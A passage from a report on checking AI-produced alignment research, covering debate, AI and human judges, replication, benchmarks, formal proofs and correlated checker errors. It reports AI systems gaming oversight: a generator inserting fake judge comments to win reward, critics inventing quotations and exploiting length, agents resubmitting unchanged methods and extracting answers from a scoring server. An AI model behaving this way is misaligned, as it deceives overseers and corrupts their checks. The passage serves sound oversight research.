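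For an input of a million bits, they put the requirement at around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is slightly too low as a general figure, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size. By their own formula, a computation whose length is the square of the input's needs 43. Both numbers are still tiny compared with the million bits in the input.

The measure does not convert directly into human hours, because it counts every bit equally. The judge uses most of the 43 bits only to find where to look, which takes a moment, and most of the work is one local check. For arithmetic or code, that could cut a four-hour review to a few minutes. But in a research report, a single bit might be the answer to "Would a model recognise this prompt as a test?", which could take an expert an afternoon to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language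 models need as little reading as the theory predicts, and how to count judgements that depend on human values.

The theory also assumes a judge who reads every bit correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study what happens when the person checking makes mistakes. In their set-up, a model defends a claim and the person tests parts of it, accepting the claim only after enough checks have passed. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim can still be kept below a chosen limit. This requires knowing in advance how often a check will pass a false claim and how often the person will carry it out wrongly, and nobody has those rates for alignment research.

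Extra checks raise the false alarm rate, as extra targeted reviews do. Small checks also have to make sense out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

Their example of a conference schedule shows how an opponent in a debate can reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose a schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who picks requirements at random must check 95 to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If an opponent has found it and points it out, the organiser only has to check that requirement.

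### What happens with real judges

Experiments have supported debate less consistently than theory has. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy did, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in those tests debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

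An expert checking automated research is partly in the same position as Khan and colleagues' judges, because nobody has time to read hundreds of hours of agents' logs. A critic that finds the relevant passage gives the expert new information. A program should confirm that any passage the critic quotes appears in the log.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person in the main debate experiment chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

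The improvement is less impressive as a checking method than it sounds. Accuracy started below 50% partly because about half the participants already had false beliefs about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Confidence was a useful signal, though. In the debate and group discussion experiments, 74% of the judges who were at least 75% confident after reading the debate were right. A developer could use confidence to decide which disputes need a second opinion.

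The results for AI judges were mixed. These are the figures for models that the researchers had not given any particular beliefs:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Almost all the AI judges still ended up far more accurate than the people. The facts were probably in their training data, so debate had little to add. A new research result will not be in any model's training data, so these high scores are weak evidence that an AI judge could replace a person in reviewing one.

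Adding judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. This method multiplies the human hours needed by the number of voters. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Expanding a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy. Discussion improved panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different assigned personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain. *SLMJury*, a 2026 study of small models as judges, also found little benefit from adding judges. Its best three-judge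 jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and having judges discuss their verdicts reduced accuracy.

The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge probably matters too. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised model grew stronger. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best with an intermediate gap. If the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, it has little to learn from them, and if it is much weaker, it may not be able to evaluate their arguments. But they did not vary the gap directly, and their human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, benefited from debate.

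### Debaters trained to win

Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their debaters. As with AI reviewers, a generator trained to get its work accepted may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and so may a critic rewarded for winning. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper's argument, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest diverse juries as a possible defence.

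Human judges are vulnerable too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave people debates about detective stories in which one side used rhetorical tricks such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies. Verdicts shifted towards that side whether or not it was right.

The most direct evidence on training is fairly encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the generator wrote a solution and was rewarded based on how many of the judge's eight votes it won. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for the votes the generator lost. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

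Without a critic, the generator learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer:

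| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Without the right answers, nobody can tell when to stop training, so a method that does not deteriorate is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

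The researchers had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers take such measures.

The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received less reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Training that rewards a critic for winning can therefore bring back the made-up faults seen in the 2024 code critic. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues had found that their untrained critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong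 answers. A developer should repeat the two-part test on the critic after any further training.

Longer debates may also be more useful during training. Letting the generator reply to the critique kept verdicts more accurate with the weakened judge, but gave no advantage with the standard judge. In other experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics and saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several debate responses as a substitute for training, and found that a critic helped but optimising the critic added little.

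All of these training experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. A judge could find it harder to detect persuasive but mistaken arguments in research that depends on interpretation.

### Replacing the judge or shortening the judge's work

An AI judge saves human hours by reducing the number of results that people examine. A good debate in front of a human judge can save as many hours by reducing h, the time spent on each result. If a person could judge each of the 100 candidates in 15 minutes by reading a debate about it, judging them all would take 25 hours. Liu and colleagues expected their participants to spend about 15 minutes on the whole task.

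| Arrangement | Human hours | Verified results | Hours each | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, experts audit 10% | 26.4 | 64.8 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Person judges each debate, as accurate as the AI | 25 | 66 | 0.38 | 18% |
| Person judges each debate, right 57.6% of the time | 25 | 51.5 | 0.49 | 33% |

The last row uses the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' participants for both sound and wrong results. The participants were not experts in the subjects they judged, so alignment researchers should do better, but nobody has measured by how much. At the participants' accuracy, judging all 100 debates would only reduce the share of wrong results from 40% among the original candidates to 33%.

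Whether 15 minutes is realistic depends on the kind of disagreement. In the earlier honesty test, a critic might ask for the result on only the prompts that look like ordinary use. The judge would see that training had not reduced the number of lies on those prompts and could reject the claim in minutes, because the objection replaces a vague question about whether the evaluation is valid with a comparison of two numbers. No such comparison is available if the dispute is about whether a model that behaves honestly on ordinary prompts will still do so when it has far more power. The judge would have to choose between two plausible arguments, and might do better to spend the four hours examining the work.

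Saunders and colleagues' raters did not get faster when a model helped them, because they still had to list every fault. To save time, a developer has to give the judge a narrower task, such as ruling on one disputed step. The most useful missing measurement is how long experts take to do this narrower task on research with known flaws.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by having an AI judge accept results to which the critic does not object and an expert rule on the disputed ones. In the 100-candidate example, the AI checker rejected 34 results, of which six were sound. At 15 minutes each, an expert could settle all 34 in 8.5 hours. If the expert recognised the six sound results, recovering each would take about 1.4 hours, compared with 23 hours if every re-examination took four hours. The expert would still not see the 12 wrong results that the checker let through, since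 no one would have objected to them, unless they fell in the audit sample.

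## Replication by separate models and mechanical checks

A critic or judge works from the record of an experiment, while replication gives the checker new evidence to compare with the generator's claim. Replication comes in three strengths, depending on how much of the original work the checker reuses.

| | Rerunning the code | Rebuilding the experiment | Testing in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
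| What the checker gets | code, data and settings | the written description, without the code | the claim and the method |
| What a match shows | the code produces the reported numbers | the numbers do not depend on a slip in one codebase | the claim holds beyond the original data or model |
| What a mismatch leaves open | whether the result is wrong or the software differs | whether the original, the rebuild or the description is at fault | whether the claim is false or only narrower than stated |
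| Computing cost | one more run | one more run, plus the agent's false starts | several runs, often on larger models |
| Human time, if agents do the work | minutes | hours for each mismatch | days to build the test, which later results can reuse |

The human times are rough guesses.

### Code that runs and is still wrong

Rerunning code repeats any mistake in it. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports on teams that re-examined 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. The teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time, but they found coding errors in roughly a quarter of the articles. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), a World Bank blog post that is often the source for this finding, gives the number as 26 articles. Some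 articles had many duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable, and others used a different statistical model from the one they described.

Rerunning the code missed at least 38% of the articles with coding errors. At most 16 of the 110 articles failed to reproduce, so at least ten of the 26 with coding errors passed. If errors were equally common in articles that did and did not reproduce, rerunning missed about 85% of the articles with errors, and passing was no evidence that the code was right. Not all of the errors affected an article's conclusions, but the teams probably missed some errors too, because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

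AI-written code may make this worse, because agents that test their own work remove the errors that a rerun would have caught. Singh and her co-authors cite a test in which agents wrote econometric code. When the agents could run and correct their code, the share of correct results rose from 79% to 97%, but in every remaining failure the code ran normally and gave wrong numbers.

The World Bank team has therefore turned its checklists for human code reviewers into instructions for an AI agent, which reads the code without running it and applies more than 60 checks. In a small trial, the agent found all three silent errors the team had planted. Three errors are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the agent at least looks for faults that rerunning the code would reproduce.

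Rerunning code is still worth doing because it catches invented numbers, missing files and results that depend on one machine. Only one in five code packages that the World Bank team checks reproduces as submitted. Agents can do most of this work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, 2026) reports that agents now do so well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing papers from their own code, that accuracy no longer separates the best ones. In a small randomised experiment, people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone.

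A developer should also change the random seeds when rerunning an experiment. New seeds take no extra compute and expose results that came from a lucky seed, which an exact rerun would reproduce. They would also counter the most common kind of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught among their automated researchers. In 26 of 39 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise.

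### Rebuilding without the code

An agent that works only from a description is unlikely to repeat the generator's errors, such as duplicating the same observations or mislabeling the same variable. Some of Brodeur's teams did a weaker version of this, rewriting an analysis in different software with the original code at hand. They found major differences in three of 23 attempts and minor ones in ten.

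When a replication's results differ from the original's, it is hard to know what the difference means. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* argues that replicating an article is the best way to find its ambiguities, many of which its writer has not noticed. *The reliability of replications* points out that software versions and personal habits of data processing can change the numbers even when researchers start from the same data and methods. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by having an AI monitor reject any method whose write-up left out a detail needed to reproduce it.

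The rebuilding agent may also fail. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates are sound, as in the earlier example, and that a rebuild matches a wrong result only 5% of the time. The value of the check then depends on how often the agent can rebuild a sound result.

| Chance of rebuilding a sound result | Matches | Wrong share of matches | Sound share of mismatches | Hours per verified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
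| 20% | 14 | 14% | 56% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 56 | 4% | 14% | 2.8 |

The last column assumes that the developer accepts every match without review, and that experts spend four hours on each mismatch and always judge it correctly. With a weak agent, most mismatches are false alarms, and experts save little time compared with the 6.7 hours they need without a checker. With a strong agent, the developer could discard all the mismatches and still keep 54 of the 60 sound results, using almost no expert time. The 5% figure is optimistic if the rebuilding agent tends to make the same mistakes as the generator.

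### How well agents rebuild machine learning papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, gave agents 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and barred them from using the authors' code. Each agent had up to 12 hours to write its own code, including a single script to reproduce the results. The researchers then ran that script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers an agent had typed in.

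The attempts were scored against 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by importance and written with the help of the papers' authors. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. People who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% on the same three papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each.

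Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers used the model o3-mini instead, at a cost of about $66. To test it, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the model's grades with their own. The model's grades matched theirs on about 83% of the criteria, with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. Using o1 as the grader raised the F1 score to only 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

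The average paper has 416 criteria, so a grader with 83% accuracy would mark about 70 of them wrong per attempt. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out in the overall score, but a lenient grader would inflate it. The validation also did not include submissions designed to fool the grader, and this gap matters more when agents benefit from passing.

The researchers released a cheaper version of the test that grades the code by reading it, without running it. With the same prompts, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. Its results on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so code that looks right is a poor predictor of whether a replication works.

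These scores come from models nearly two years old, and newer scores are hard to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, found no later results for this test. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard lists a single model, Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%, possibly on the cheaper version. Related tests suggest rapid progress, though not on every kind of task. According to the survey, the best score on a set of machine learning competitions rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. But no agent tested on PRBench, a 2026 benchmark, reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Almost all of these results predate the strongest current models, so they probably understate what agents can do.

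Agents already cost less than researchers. Running o1 on one paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. A researcher working for 48 hours at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, would cost $7,200. Writing the grading criteria took several weeks per paper, but a developer checking a new result could skip most of that work. It would only need to choose a few headline numbers and decide in advance how closely the replication must match them.

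PaperBench measures how well an agent can rebuild papers that are presumed correct, so it gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. To measure the miss rate, a developer could plant errors in the code behind some of its own sound results, leave the descriptions unchanged, and count how often a rebuild still matches the corrupted numbers.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

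When a claim is about performance on a fixed test, a new setting can replace the reviewer's judgement altogether. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study is the fullest example in alignment research. Its agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into a harmful answer
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
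- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the agents worked to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. The score on each one was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

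The researchers combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 37.5%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

No expert had to decide whether a method was convincing, because each of the leading methods faced further tests:

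| Test | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | methods fitted to the known benchmarks | better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| A model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | quirks of one small model | the gain persisted |
| Petri, an AI auditor that holds conversations meant to draw out bad behaviour | gains limited to benchmark questions | better on almost every failure, at one, three and five turns |

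The researchers used the hidden benchmark both to choose which leading method to take forward and to evaluate that method, so its score there is slightly inflated. They did not use Petri to select anything, so the Petri audit is the less biased test. The extra tests were useful because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

The improvements were real but partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

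As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150. Choosing the method with the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates how good it is. If all the methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of two points, the winner would still score about five points above average. The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, and it is weak evidence of what experts could do with the same feedback.

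The tests removed the need for experts to review each method, but people first had to choose and validate the benchmarks. If that took the 400 fixed hours used in the earlier example, it would average 15 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 40 hours for each of the ten methods the study reports as its results. A developer that quotes the 15-minute figure is counting discarded attempts as verified results. The time per result falls only if later projects reuse the benchmarks, and the researchers warn that people must keep adapting benchmarks as models improve.

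### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

The blog version of the study says that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper instead refers to evaluations specified in advance, and its title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The paper's wording is more accurate, because people chose what to measure and another language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks.

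Replication could miss the flaw in the earlier honesty test, where the model had only learned to recognise most of the prompts as tests. An agent rebuilding the experiment from its description would probably write prompts in the same artificial style and see the same apparent improvement. A hidden benchmark would help only if its prompts looked like ordinary use, and a larger model might be better at recognising tests.

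Passing more tests is therefore strong evidence only if the tests would not all fail for the same reason. Petri's conversations vary more than benchmark questions, but they are also simulations, and a model might recognise them too. To address this, Chen and colleagues ran a later experiment in which they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which works as long as they can measure that awareness.

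In that experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the audit was not an independent test, although it had been for the small models. The released model had also been trained for many problems outside these ten.

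A benchmark can also define a failure too narrowly. The study treats sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief. A model could stop doing that and still praise a user's bad business plan, and replicating the benchmark result would not reveal this. Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or have not yet appeared. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

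Evidence from other fields shows how much the choice of new setting matters. Brodeur's teams found that 87% of statistically significant results held up when they added new data, such as a more recent wave of the same survey. Earlier projects that repeated psychology and social science experiments with new data reported replication rates of 50% to 66%. The studies differ in several ways, but adding a year to a survey is an easier test than running a new experiment. An automated checker that chooses its own test could therefore pass more results by choosing an easy one.

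### Proofs that a computer checks

A program can check a mathematical proof without sampling or expert opinion. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI agent writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the steps before it. Writing the proof is the hard part. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean needs every trivial step that a human author would skip.

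AI agents have made formalising proofs much faster. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, from which every finite group is built. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. The formal version has 43.1 million lines. Torres reports that Anthropic's agents can now formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September.

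Nobody has to read those 43.1 million lines, which would take almost 12,000 hours at one line a second. The kernel is also stricter than human review. The agents' work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, along with many small errors. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe the most substantial departure, a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem another way.

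The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the classification. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant pointed out that an earlier formal statement included the claim that every finite simple group is on the list but omitted the claim that every group on the list is simple. Another participant added that the groups also have to be finite.

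The definitions need the same attention. The list contains 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups, the largest of which is the Monster. If the formal definition of the Monster also included other groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended, but Lean would still accept the proof. Experts therefore have to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, and confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions.

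Some of that reading can be done mechanically. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds many of the groups explicitly and proves known facts about them, such as their number of elements. For example, the smallest of the 26 sporadic groups has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. Passing such tests rules out some mistakes but doesn't prove that a definition is right.

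The benefit for alignment research is narrower. A developer could formalise the guarantee for prover-estimator debate. Lean would confirm that the guarantee follows from the stability assumption, but not that real research arguments satisfy that assumption. A developer could also prove properties of its own systems, such as that a scoring server never returns more than ten scores to an agent. In the April study, agents extracted answers from scores the server was supposed to return. A proof would have prevented this only if someone had anticipated the leak and ruled it out in the formal statement. Nobody yet has a formal definition of honesty that a proof about a large language model could use.

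### How much alignment work allows these checks

No published count seems to exist of how much alignment research a mechanical check could settle. A rough estimate can start from the main kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Can a fixed measurement settle the main claim? | Can a formal proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a failure that has good benchmarks | mostly | no |
| Training strong models with weak supervision | mostly, where answers are known | no |
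| Detecting known kinds of cheating or sabotage | mostly, on planted cases | no |
| Explaining a model's internal workings | partly | no |
| Designing tests for new kinds of bad behaviour | partly | no |
| Predicting failures nobody has yet observed | rarely | no |
| Theory, such as proofs about debate | no | the theorems, but not their assumptions |
| Arguing that a system is safe to deploy | no | no |

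Measurement mostly settles three of the eight kinds of work. A reasonable guess is that it could decide between a quarter and two-fifths of alignment results, allowing for partial cases and for claims that go beyond their benchmarks. Formal proof could probably decide less than 5%, since most of the field is experimental. Nearly all experimental work can be rerun, but this settles only whether the code produces the reported numbers. These estimates are judgements that give each kind of work equal weight, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

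The share of results that measurement can settle limits how much time mechanical checks can save. Suppose measurement settles a third of a developer's verified results without using any expert time, and experts check the rest without help at 6.7 hours each. The average expert time per result falls only to 4.4 hours. To get it below one hour, measurement would have to settle more than 85% of the results.

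Agents produce results fastest where a score exists, so with automation, benchmark improvements might soon make up 90% of a developer's verified results. The average expert time needed to check a result would fall to about 40 minutes, but the rest of the field would be no easier to check. Each argument about whether a model is safe to deploy would take as many expert hours as before.

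## Errors that generator and checker share

AI checkers are cheap, so a developer could try to make up for their misses by running several on every result. If each checker misses 30% of errors and the misses are independent, 9% of errors get past two checkers and about 0.2% get past five.

That calculation assumes every error is equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that three-quarters of a generator's errors are easy, and a checker misses each of them with probability 0.1. The other quarter are hard, and a checker misses each of those with probability 0.9. The average miss rate is still 0.3, but two checkers together miss far more than 9%:

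one checker: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

two checkers: 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21

| Checkers | Errors missed by all, if equally hard | Errors missed by all, if a quarter are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 9% |

The first checker catches most of the easy errors, so three-quarters of the errors it misses are hard ones. The second checker misses 70% of those remaining errors. This can happen even if the checkers share no code or training. Their verdicts on any particular error are independent, and the correlation comes entirely from some errors being harder to catch than others.

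### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Writing θ for this difficulty, the chance that two independently written versions both fail on a random input is:

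P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

For checkers, the inputs are wrong results, and θ is the chance that a checker passes a particular one. In the example, the square of the mean is 0.09 and the variance is 0.12, which add up to the 21%. The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to catch. Otherwise, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the chance that both checkers miss an error.

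Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests.

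Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 tests with shared failures, a tenth of the number observed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways that three points can lie on a line. Shared faults appeared across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

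Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be common partly because testing removes the unusual ones first. The same would apply to research that has already been through several AI checkers. They limited their conclusion to one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of multiple versions by assuming that they fail independently, but not that multiple versions are useless.

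Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to program versions that teams deliberately build by different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how much the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can be close to zero, or negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

The kind of checker therefore matters more than the number of checkers. Suppose a developer pairs one checker from the example with a different kind of check, such as rebuilding the experiment from its description. Even if the new check misses half of all errors, the two together miss 15%, as long as the new check's misses are unrelated to the first checker's. It would take four checkers of the original kind to get to 15%.

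### When every checker has to accept

Extra checkers also reject more sound results. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 60 are sound and each checker rejects 10% of those. If false alarms are independent and a result needs every checker's approval, the numbers are:

| Checkers | Sound results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Wrong share after a 10% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 12 | 17% |
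| 2 | 49 | 8 | 13% |
| 3 | 44 | 7 | 13% |
| 5 | 35 | 6 | 13% |
| 10 | 21 | 3 | 13% |

A checker passes 90% of hard errors and 90% of sound results. Each checker added after the second therefore removes the same fraction of both, which discards sound research without making the accepted results more reliable.

Adding checkers can also increase the share of accepted results that are wrong. If checkers pass hard errors 95% of the time, and pass slightly fewer easy ones so that the average stays at 30%, that share falls from 17% with one checker to 15% with two, then rises to 20% with ten. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) proves more generally that whether a long chain of checkers helps, levels off or does harm depends on which is more common, wrong results that nearly always pass or sound results that nearly always pass. In one of Han's examples, a checker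 accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet almost every answer that passes a long enough chain is wrong.

If a family of checkers cannot detect some errors, adding more checkers from that family also cannot reduce the number of wrong results accepted below a certain minimum. Suppose checkers of one kind always miss four of the 40 wrong candidates. Even if they caught the other 36 and raised no false alarms, four of the 64 accepted results would be wrong before an audit.

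Replacing a single checker with a majority vote of three reduces the share of sound results rejected from 10% to about 3%. But it reduces the share of errors missed only from 30% to 26%, and it increases the share of hard errors passed from 90% to 97%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to allocate computing for checking answers, likewise warns that adding AI judges can make them more likely to accept wrong answers when they share blind spots.

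The same reasoning applies when the final check is human. If an expert misses 10% of errors and an AI filter misses 30%, the wrong share was 2.4% assuming independent misses, compared with 7% for the expert alone. But if the expert misses only hard errors, passing 40% of them, and the filter passes 90% of hard errors, the wrong share with the filter is 7%. The filter still saves reading time but no longer improves accuracy.

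### How alike language models' mistakes are

How much of this applies to AI checkers depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas a match would be expected a third of the time if they guessed at random among three wrong options.

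This figure matters for any checker that solves a problem itself and compares answers, because a matching wrong answer looks like confirmation. Models with the same architecture or from the same company shared more errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether similar models also judge each other more kindly. They needed a measure of similarity that does not simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

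similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble other good models. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version.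 Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models became more capable.

Those models are now old, but measurements from 2026 mostly show the same pattern, though they cover very different tasks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was their own than when it was another model's. At those ratios, a checker that passes 30% of another model's errors would pass 50% to 79% of its own. This is a strong reason not to let a generator's own model act as its only checker, even in a fresh session.

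Using a different model as the checker removes this bias but leaves errors on cases that all models find hard. *LR-Robot* (2026) had five models classify 417 finance papers and found that their worst mistakes fell on the same papers, apparently because the abstracts were ambiguous. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised judging models and general language models agreed with each other more than with human raters. Combining the two types improved results only slightly, and using more expensive models did not help. The study could not separate the effect of shared training from that of unstated conventions among the raters. In both studies, some apparent errors may be cases where the human labels are debatable, and a developer should expect the same on fuzzy alignment tasks.

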